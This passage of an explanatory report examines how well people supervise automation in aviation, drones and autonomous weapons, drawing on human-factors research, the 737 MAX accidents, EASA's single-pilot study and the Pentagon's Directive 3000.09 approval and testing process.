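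If Autoland failed on one landing in 100, it would remove about 99 percent of the risk for passengers who would otherwise almost certainly die. But it would make a crash ten times as likely for a healthy crew that had a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing when landing the aircraft itself in the same emergency.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in service on 20 December 2025, on an aircraft with a healthy crew. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They left it on and monitored it because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The system announced "pilot incapacitation" over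 the radio and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

The company that installed the system called this level of autonomy "operational and proven". One successful landing is weak evidence, because it rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. Most of the evidence for Autoland's reliability comes from Garmin's tests.

The Air Current found that the flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The manual also omits the fact that the system cannot break off a landing and try again, which a supervising crew would want to know. The FAA confirmed that partly incapacitated pilots may use the system and said it was investigating the event. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event.

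Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, cannot rely on Garmin's argument because its system is intended for normal use. The company is designing the system to meet or exceed the existing standards for automatic landing. The landing aid's developer would be in the same position, since pilots would use the aid on ordinary approaches they could have flown safely themselves.

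## How well people supervise automation in flight

The landing aid's developer needs the pilot to climb away when a warning sounds and to notice a wrong position without one. People are much worse at the second task, for reasons that have little to do with effort or talent.

### Why watching is harder than doing

Engineers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include handling emergencies. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from cockpits.

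People lose skill at tasks they stop doing. They usually take over from automation because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they are out of practice. An operator who has only watched a process for months may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Later evidence from airline pilots partly contradicts this. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of their position without the computer, work out the next step and recognise a failed instrument.

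People who only watch a system also lose awareness of what it is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over within seconds must decide with very little information.

A human supervisor also has no good way to check the machine. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A pilot using the landing aid has this problem, because nobody can estimate the distance to the runway by eye as precisely as the network is supposed to.

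Attention also fades during a long watch. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He sat servicemen in front of a blank clock face whose pointer moved one step a second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. In a two-hour session, the watchers missed 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour, then 26, 27 and 28 percent in the next three.

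Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for the claim that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's figures are less absolute, since the watchers still caught nearly three quarters of the signals at the end. But a safety case needs far better than that. If the landing aid's network gives wrong guidance on one landing in 100,000 and the pilot misses 16 percent of those errors, the rate of uncorrected errors is

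10⁻⁵ × 0.16 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶,

which is 1,600 times the target. The clock test is only a rough guide to flying. An approach with the aid lasts 80 seconds, too short for attention to fade in the way Mackworth measured, and a large error might be easier to see than a double jump. On the other hand, Mackworth's watchers saw 24 signals an hour. A pilot who makes 10,000 landings with the aid has a 90 percent chance of never seeing an error at all.

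People come to rely too much on a machine that has long worked well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers three flight-simulation tasks at once and automated one of them, which was monitoring the engine gauges. The volunteers caught 82 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied during the session, but only 33 percent when it stayed constant. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the volunteers with three tasks were probably not just being lazy. They reasonably spent their attention on their other work, as a pilot does during landing.

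### Four stages of automation

Whether people stay alert depends partly on which tasks the machine takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages, shown here for the landing aid:

| Stage | Task | In the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information acquisition | Gather and filter data | The camera takes a picture and software shrinks it |
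| 2. Information analysis | Work out what the data mean | The network finds the runway's corners, and geometry gives the aircraft's position |
| 3. Decision selection | Choose what to do | Software continues the approach or abandons it |
| 4. Action implementation | Carry out the choice | The autopilot steers |

A designer can set a different level of automation at each stage. At stage 3, for example, the machine might offer options, act unless the pilot objects, or act without the pilot's input. Treating each stage separately describes real systems better than a single scale of autonomy, which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later rejected. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend choosing the levels mainly by how they affect the person's workload, awareness, reliance on the machine and skill, and then considering reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

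If the landing aid only drew the runway's outline on a display, it would automate stages 1 and 2, and the pilot would still choose and steer. With the autopilot connected, the aid automates all four stages.

### What experiments have found

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested whether a higher degree of automation helps performance in normal operation but harms it when the automation fails. They pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

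In normal operation, the average correlation between the degree of automation and task performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, it was −0.34 across nine. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation rose (−0.29), as did reported workload (−0.24), though these results varied widely between experiments.

The trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that people stay readier to take over when they choose the action themselves. But the evidence is thin, because only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the data, and most of the 18 experiments used students.

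A separate experiment on finding and attacking targets supports the same conclusion. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation, and partial automation in which the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. People tracked least accurately under manual control, but they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

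Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these predict much about real work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should build principles from observation instead of deducing performance from laboratory data. This is a good reason not to assume that the −0.90 figure holds for airliners. But the Boeing 747 study found similar weaknesses in professional pilots, so there is no reason to think they are immune.

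Research on driving is also divided. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found unsuitable levels of workload in partly automated cars, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Two crashes of new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would correct a fault in an automatic function, but nobody had properly tested whether they would.

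The function was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing added it because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high nose angles. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds to push the nose down. A pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would act again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor still read high. The aircraft had two such sensors, and MCAS used one at a time.

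Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition. That grade allows a much higher failure rate than the catastrophic grade does, and it allows a system to depend on a single sensor. Boeing justified the grade by assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, one to notice and three to react. In four seconds MCAS moved the tail about 1.1 degrees, less than half of MCAS's full range. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic.

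The crews had to deal with several alerts as well as the movement of the tail. On Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, a wrongly calibrated sensor triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column from take-off. Other alerts showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit gave different speeds and altitudes. MCAS, which the pilots' manual did not mention, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The day before, a different crew with a third pilot in the cockpit had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

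After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive warning pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and telling them to switch off the motor that moves the tail if this happened, but it did not mention MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying fast with its engines still at take-off power, and they could not turn the tail back by hand. Power to the motor was later restored, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off.

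The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on Boeing's assumptions in September 2019. It found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail's movement alone and had not simulated the sensor failure, with all the other alerts that it would set off. The NTSB recommended that:

- Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with the combined effect of all these alerts in mind, and the FAA require the same for other airliners where the maker had assumed immediate and correct action by pilots;
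- the FAA develop sound methods, with experts in human performance, for checking such assumptions;
- the FAA set design standards for tools that help a crew work out which failure lies behind many alerts.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported the following month. It recommended that the FAA assess how changes affect the whole aircraft rather than reviewing them piece by piece. It also recommended that the agency hire more human factors specialists and involve them throughout certification.

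Investigators disagreed about how much the pilots contributed. In its comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down but argued that the crew could have recovered by using trim and engine power correctly. Even if that is right, it does not justify Boeing's assumption. A safety assessment has to cover the crews who will actually fly, including confused ones, and two of the three crews that met the fault lost their aircraft.

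When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to the aircraft and to pilot training. MCAS now compares the two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes the nose down more than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. Pilots must train for the failure in a simulator.

The landing aid's developer could easily repeat Boeing's mistake. If the pilot had to climb away by hand and took ten seconds to respond instead of two, the airliner would lose about 42 metres of height instead of 11. The aid would then have to hand over control roughly 800 metres before the aiming point. The developer should measure the delay with ordinary crews and realistic alerts, and design for the slow responses rather than the average.

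### One pilot in the cruise

A second pilot is a safeguard against mistakes by the first. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. This could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. Single-pilot operations would go further, with one pilot for the whole flight.

According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval of the first idea between 2019 and 2022. Airbus argued that new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. In a Reuters report carried in Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023), Airbus said it was studying the use of one pilot during the cruise, but not for whole flights. An industry source said the Airbus A350 would get extra automatic protection against dangers such as fire and engine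 failure.

EASA commissioned a study to find out whether one pilot could fly the cruise as safely as two. As Zon and Roelen (2025) describe in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, the researchers first set out how two pilots handle a range of situations, from routine navigation to bomb threats, and then worked out what would change with only one. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments.

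In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews flew an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In one scenario a passenger fell ill and got worse, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. One pilot left the cockpit before the trouble began and returned about two minutes after a call for help. To allow for grogginess after sleep, the returning pilot was not supposed to act or help make decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

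Automation helped a great deal. The autopilot kept working after the hydraulic failures, and clear on-screen checklists guided the lone pilots through their tasks. Several pilots said the same failures would have been far harder to handle in an older type of aircraft. Even so, three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload during those failures between 8 and 10 out of 10, while another rated it close to zero.

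The lone pilots also made mistakes that a colleague might have caught. One accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a second alert sounded. Another chose to divert to a closed airport and realised the mistake while explaining the decision to the returning colleague. Most of the returning pilots began to help before the 15 minutes were up, and several called the rule artificial. Junior pilots worried about waking a captain without good reason.

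Niedermeier and Buch state that nine crews are too few for statistics. The experiment also had no comparison group that flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout, so it can identify hazards but not measure how much danger the second pilot's absence adds.

The other experiment, in an A320 simulator, found no effect of grogginess on how crews handled an engine fire. Zon and Roelen still advise allowing for up to 35 minutes of it, because earlier research found effects that long. They identify further problems:

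- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average. No existing sensor system matches a colleague, particularly when the pilot is only partly impaired.
- No equipment or procedure can yet replace all the checks that two pilots make on each other's decisions.
- The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to 150 minutes, but healthy pilots visit the toilet a little more than two hours apart on average.

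The researchers conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that smaller crews would be as safe as present ones. The evidence is missing, partly because manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they were developing. EASA accepted the conclusion for present cockpit designs. It now wants manufacturers to prove a "smart cockpit", which would monitor the crew's alertness and reduce their workload, in ordinary two-pilot flying before it considers smaller crews. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may stay at the research stage for some years.

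Pilots' unions oppose the single-pilot concept outright. The international pilots' federation IFALPA said the study validated its concerns, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the president of the US pilots' union ALPA argues that two pilots check each other's work and share the workload, and that one can take over if the other is incapacitated.

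Unions want to protect jobs, and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but the study supports all three of these points. It does not support the stronger position that the ITF's members adopted in 2024, which is to oppose any future reduction regardless of the evidence. EASA's approach is more reasonable, because two-pilot flights can show how well a new monitoring system works while a second pilot is there to catch what it misses.

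### One person and many drones

Drone operators want to reduce supervision much further, with one person watching several aircraft at once. Robotics researchers estimate the largest workable number, called the fan-out, from two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can safely go without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. Then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

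If a drone can fly for 90 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is (90 + 30) ÷ 30 = 4. The operator spends 30 seconds on each of the four drones and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

This works only if the drones take turns perfectly, and it leaves the operator no spare time. In practice, requests for attention arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. If both times vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives these results:

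| Drones | Chance that the operator is busy when a drone needs attention | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 8 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 65% | 31 seconds |

With four drones, a drone waits for the operator, on average, as long as the operator then spends on it. Adding this wait to the interaction time lowers the fan-out to (90 + 61) ÷ 61, or about 2.5.

The operator also needs time to remember what each drone was doing, and may not notice at once that one needs help. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included such delays in a simulation, the predicted number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67 percent. Loss of awareness caused most of the delay. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36 percent.

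Emergencies are worse because one cause can affect every drone. If interference blocks satellite navigation for all four at once, the operator reaches the last one after 90 seconds, when at 25 metres per second it has flown more than 2 kilometres. If each drone needs help to begin within 45 seconds, the operator can help only two in time. The fan-out formula does not account for this because it uses average times. An operator can safely supervise more drones only if each can hold its position or land without help, and the safety argument then depends mostly on the drone rather than the operator.

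US regulators have not finished their rules for such flights. A drone's operator must normally keep it in sight or have the FAA's permission not to. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the drones would fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground, from access-controlled sites and in areas the agency had approved. Permitted uses would include deliveries, farming and surveying. The US Department of Transportation says the proposal also covers outside companies that provide traffic management. Instead of a pilot for each drone, an operator would have flight coordinators who oversee the flights and an operations supervisor who is responsible for safety.

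Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was due by 7 December. The most contested part would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones in some areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. Under the proposal, the pilot of a small aircraft would have to spot an even smaller drone, which is another of the watching tasks that people do badly.

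### Training, displays and workload

Some measures do make people better supervisors, though most of the evidence comes from small laboratory studies.

Training works best when it includes failures of the automation. Bahner and colleagues (2008) let some trainees experience a diagnostic aid's rare mistakes, and these trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who were only told it could make mistakes. This reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Bainbridge also recommended regular hands-on control, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators need practice in general problem-solving as well as set responses. For the landing aid, simulator sessions should include approaches on which it is wrong and gives no warning. The developer should not plant such errors in real flights because Bainbridge notes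 that people stop trusting a system that fails too often.

Displays help when they show how close the machine is to its limits. Seppelt and Lee (2007) gave drivers a continuous display of what an automatic cruise control was sensing, and the drivers relied on it more appropriately and took over sooner when it could not handle the situation. Onnasch and colleagues looked for a similar benefit across their 18 experiments and did not find one, but they had too few studies to rule it out. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. Designers could apply this advice to the landing aid by showing the gap between the network's position estimate and the satellite one as it widens, well before it reaches the warning limit.

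Experiments also support several ways of managing workload. In Mackworth's experiments, watchers kept up their performance much better if they learned at once whether they had caught or missed a signal, or if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people detected more of the automation's failures after taking back an automated task for ten minutes partway through a session. Merely giving watchers something to do is less useful, because, as Bainbridge observes, people who must log readings can write down the numbers without noticing what they are.

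Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, warn that training, procedures, design and automation can all add to the problems they are meant to solve. The 15-minute recovery rule in the A350 experiment is an example, because it left one pilot to handle an emergency alone. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed how far engineers had solved Bainbridge's problems and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

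None of these measures would bring pilots close to missing only one error in 10,000. The landing aid's developer would do better to have an independent monitor detect the errors and ask the pilot only to respond to its warnings. The developer can then test that response in a simulator, with hundreds of ordinary crews if necessary, whereas no practical experiment could measure how often pilots notice an error that most of them will never encounter.

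## How the US military tests and approves autonomous weapons

The Pentagon approves its own weapons, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an outside authority that its design is safe. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the procedure and conditions for designing, testing and approving weapons with autonomous functions. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012. Breaking Defense reports that the current version does not prohibit any particular weapon.

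### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the targets:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier |
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | A drone that searches an area and attacks any rocket launcher it recognises |
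| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | A gun that fires at incoming drones while an operator watches |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time its shots and steer itself, as long as an operator chooses what to attack. The operator may choose a particular formation of tanks, but "every tank of this model" is too general to count as a choice of target. For example, a missile sent against six tanks on a certain road is semi-autonomous, while one allowed to attack any similar tank in the valley is autonomous.

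Missiles that find their target only after launch are harder to classify. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets will be in the sensor's view. Suppose such a missile flies for 60 seconds towards a column of tanks moving at 10 metres per second. By the time its sensor switches on, the column may be 600 metres from where the operator saw it, and other vehicles may have taken its place. The missile could then hit something nobody selected and still be semi-autonomous under the directive.

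The directive does not cover some systems, including mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones, and software that recommends targets to commanders but is not part of a weapon.

### Staying within set limits

A weapon must complete its attacks within time, geographic and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing. These limits resemble the operational design domain of a civil system, and the weapon needs something like a runtime monitor to enforce them.

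Suppose a commander allows a drone to search a square 10 kilometres on each side for 30 minutes. If the enemy jams its radio, the drone can't request input, so it has to stop attacking when it reaches a limit. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the drone must estimate its position from its own motion sensors. If the error grows by 30 metres a minute, the drone could be 900 metres from its estimated position after half an hour. To ensure it stays inside the square, the software would have to keep it 900 metres from every edge, which leaves 67 of the 100 square kilometres. Without that margin, the drone could attack a target outside the square without its software recording a violation.

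The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase whose meaning is disputed. It is more specific about controls, which must let a trained operator distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's, see the system's status, and follow clear steps to switch functions on and off.

### Two weapons in the approval process

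The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs approval from senior officials. It gives different results for two imagined weapons, both new designs. One is a gun that protects an army base by shooting down incoming drones, with an operator who can stop it. The other is the drone that searches for rocket launchers.

| Question in the flow chart | Base-defence gun | Search-and-attack drone |
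|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or will it operate only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No | No |
| Is it an operator-supervised weapon against equipment, defending a crewed vehicle or staffed base from sudden or massed attack? | Yes | No |
| Is it an operator-supervised weapon against equipment, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels? | Not needed | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment? | Not needed | No |
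| Result | No senior review | Senior review before development and again before fielding |

Three officials must approve the drone at each of the two reviews. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports them.

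The first review comes before formal development, which usually starts only after engineers have completed a preliminary design. Reviewers at that stage judge a design and a set of plans. Before fielding, they judge what the developer has built and tested:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations of the controls, training and procedures confirm it |
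| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions |
| Unintended behaviour | The design reduces the chance and effects of failure | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct it |
| Changes in use | The design includes limits on time and place | A monitoring scheme is in place |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

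"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, whatever the programme is called. The army could try the drone in an exercise without the second approval, but it would need that approval before using the drone in war, even if it called the drone a "prototype".

An approved drone needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Teaching it to recognise radar trucks would probably require new reviews, as would moving it from a desert to a city. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether retraining the drone's network would require them if it still attacked the same targets in the same place.

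The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the directive's separate testing requirement still applies.

### What the exempt gun still has to do

The gun is exempt from the senior review, but the army must still test it, have lawyers review it and record the reason for the exemption. The exemption depends on how the army uses the gun. If a commander wanted it to fire automatically at people climbing the fence, it would no longer count as a weapon against equipment, and the commander would need specific approval.

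The argument for this exemption is that the gun protects a small area from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. But a supervisor can also do least during such attacks. A drone detected 1,500 metres away and flying at 50 metres per second arrives in 30 seconds. If 20 arrive together, the operator has an average of 1.5 seconds to consider each one, less than half the four seconds that Boeing allowed pilots for a single fault in the 737 MAX. The operator can't check every target and can realistically only stop the gun, for example when a friendly helicopter approaches. Stopping it for five seconds would let the attacking drones come 250 metres closer.

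The gun's safety therefore depends mainly on how well it tells a drone from a helicopter, which the army has to establish beforehand.

### What the tests must cover

The directive requires testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they need a senior review. Engineers verify the hardware and software, including their resistance to cyberattack. The military then runs developmental tests to find faults while the design can still change, and operational tests under realistic conditions. Testers also have to analyse unexpected behaviour that emerges when the parts work together.

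An operational test must include an adversary who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures. For the search-and-attack drone, a team might play the enemy by hiding launchers under nets, setting out decoys, parking lorries nearby and jamming signals. After seeing how the drone reacts, the team would change its methods and try again.

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" rather than setting a maximum failure rate like aviation's one in a billion. Under the directive, developers are to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, which it specifies does not mean eliminating risk by never attacking. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

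Testers still need some number to judge a test. By the rule that applies to failure-free flight hours, if the drone attacked none of the civilian lorries in 300 independent encounters, testers could be 95 percent confident that it attacks fewer than one in 100. At a rate just under that limit, drones of this kind would wrongly attack almost 50 lorries if they met 5,000 in a campaign. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without an attack, which is feasible in a simulator but difficult on a test range.

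After a weapon's first operational trials, the military collects data from it and checks that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features, using automated tests and simulation wherever feasible. The directive describes a weapon's behaviour as a set of operating states and the possible moves between them. The drone's states might be travelling, searching, attacking and returning. If engineers add a state in which the drone circles while waiting for instructions, testers examine its behaviour in that state. A change to the moves between states, such as letting the drone attack on its way home, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

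The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing.

### Why an enemy makes test results age faster

Test results for civil aircraft and weapons can both go out of date. But a weapon, unlike a civil aircraft's landing aid, faces an enemy who looks for the conditions in which it fails and then makes them common.

Suppose one lorry in 1,000 carries a load of long pipes, and the drone's network mistakes half of these lorries for rocket launchers. Over all lorries, the error rate is

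0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

An enemy who discovers this could put pipes on half the lorries in the area. The rate becomes

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or one in four.

The network has not changed, but its error rate is 500 times higher. The enemy could do this to waste the attacker's drones or to provoke an attack on civilians. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures in a similar way, but the developers receive its results, whereas an enemy may keep a good countermeasure secret until it matters.

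Testing also takes time. At ten encounters a day, the 300-encounter trial lasts 30 days. If the enemy changes its methods every three weeks, part of the result is out of date before the trial ends.

To address this, the directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. That is sensible, but if the algorithm is a neural network, a quick correction for lorries carrying pipes could introduce a new error with buses. The army would then have to choose between the current version, which has a known weakness, and a new one with little test evidence. A large library of recorded images and simulated encounters would help, because testers could run each new version through all of it overnight, but it could not include a countermeasure that nobody on the testers' side had thought of.

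### The operational test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an office that judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 to be independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and for the data that programmes collect afterwards. It also approves the operational test plans of major programmes and any others assigned to it. The armed services carry out much of the testing themselves, particularly for smaller programmes such as cheap drones.

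In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. In his memorandum, he justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found redundant work, which was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. The administration has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

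The directive weakens Hegseth's argument by giving the office more work. The office must develop standards for a new class of weapon and track repeated changes to those weapons after they are fielded. The services can run more of the tests, but a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to accept a favourable result, and an independent office exists to check for this.

### What is known about the senior reviews

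The senior review went unused for its first decade. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022) reports that Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process.

The Pentagon became less open after it revised the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes repeated requests for information in 2023. In August a senior official said "We have started that process" but could not say more because the details were classified. In September a spokesperson declined to comment on reviews of any particular weapon, and the department gave no explicit reason for its silence.

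The public record does not explain the lack of reviews before 2023. The military may have developed no weapons that needed review, since defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun on warships are exempt. Developers may also have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets to avoid review, or too readily classified borderline weapons as not needing it.

Because of secrecy, outsiders also do not know how many weapons officials have reviewed since, whether they rejected any, how long the reviews took, or how often the deputy secretary granted a waiver. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of a weapon's limits would help an enemy defeat it. But yearly totals of reviews, rejections and waivers would reveal little about any one weapon and would help Congress judge whether the process is too slow or too lenient.

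### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the secretary of defense, whom it calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of the directive every year. Previously, according to FedScoop, the department had to re-examine a directive only every ten years.

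NSPM-11 does not specify which parts of the directive should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for using commercial and open-source AI. It also calls for rigorous testing and requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability here means the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A revision could satisfy the memorandum by shortening the approval process, improving the tests, or both. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

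NSPM-11 also set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI used in national security. Officials must submit these methods to the White House, which will decide whether to publish them. The memorandum calls for a test range for such AI systems if Congress funds it.

The new directive was due by 3 September 2026. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for better definitions in the coming revision. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revision by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version.

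### The dispute over speed

The administration argues for faster fielding on the grounds that delay is also dangerous. In NSPM-11, it blames earlier governments for bureaucracy that kept advanced technology from troops while competitors developed autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds that AI can protect troops and make attacks precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy may be out of date after six months and that the US has to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities.

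The argument for faster approval is strongest for defensive weapons. If attacking drones change every few weeks, a base that waits a year for a better gun may lose people in the meantime. After a long approval process, a weapon may also enter service having passed tests against last year's countermeasures. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 intended to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

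Weakening the senior review is harder to justify on these grounds. The base-defence gun doesn't need that review, and the deputy secretary can already waive it for any weapon in an emergency. No weapon went through the review in its first ten years, so the review itself could not have delayed one in that time. It may have discouraged developers from proposing autonomous weapons, but nobody has published evidence of this.

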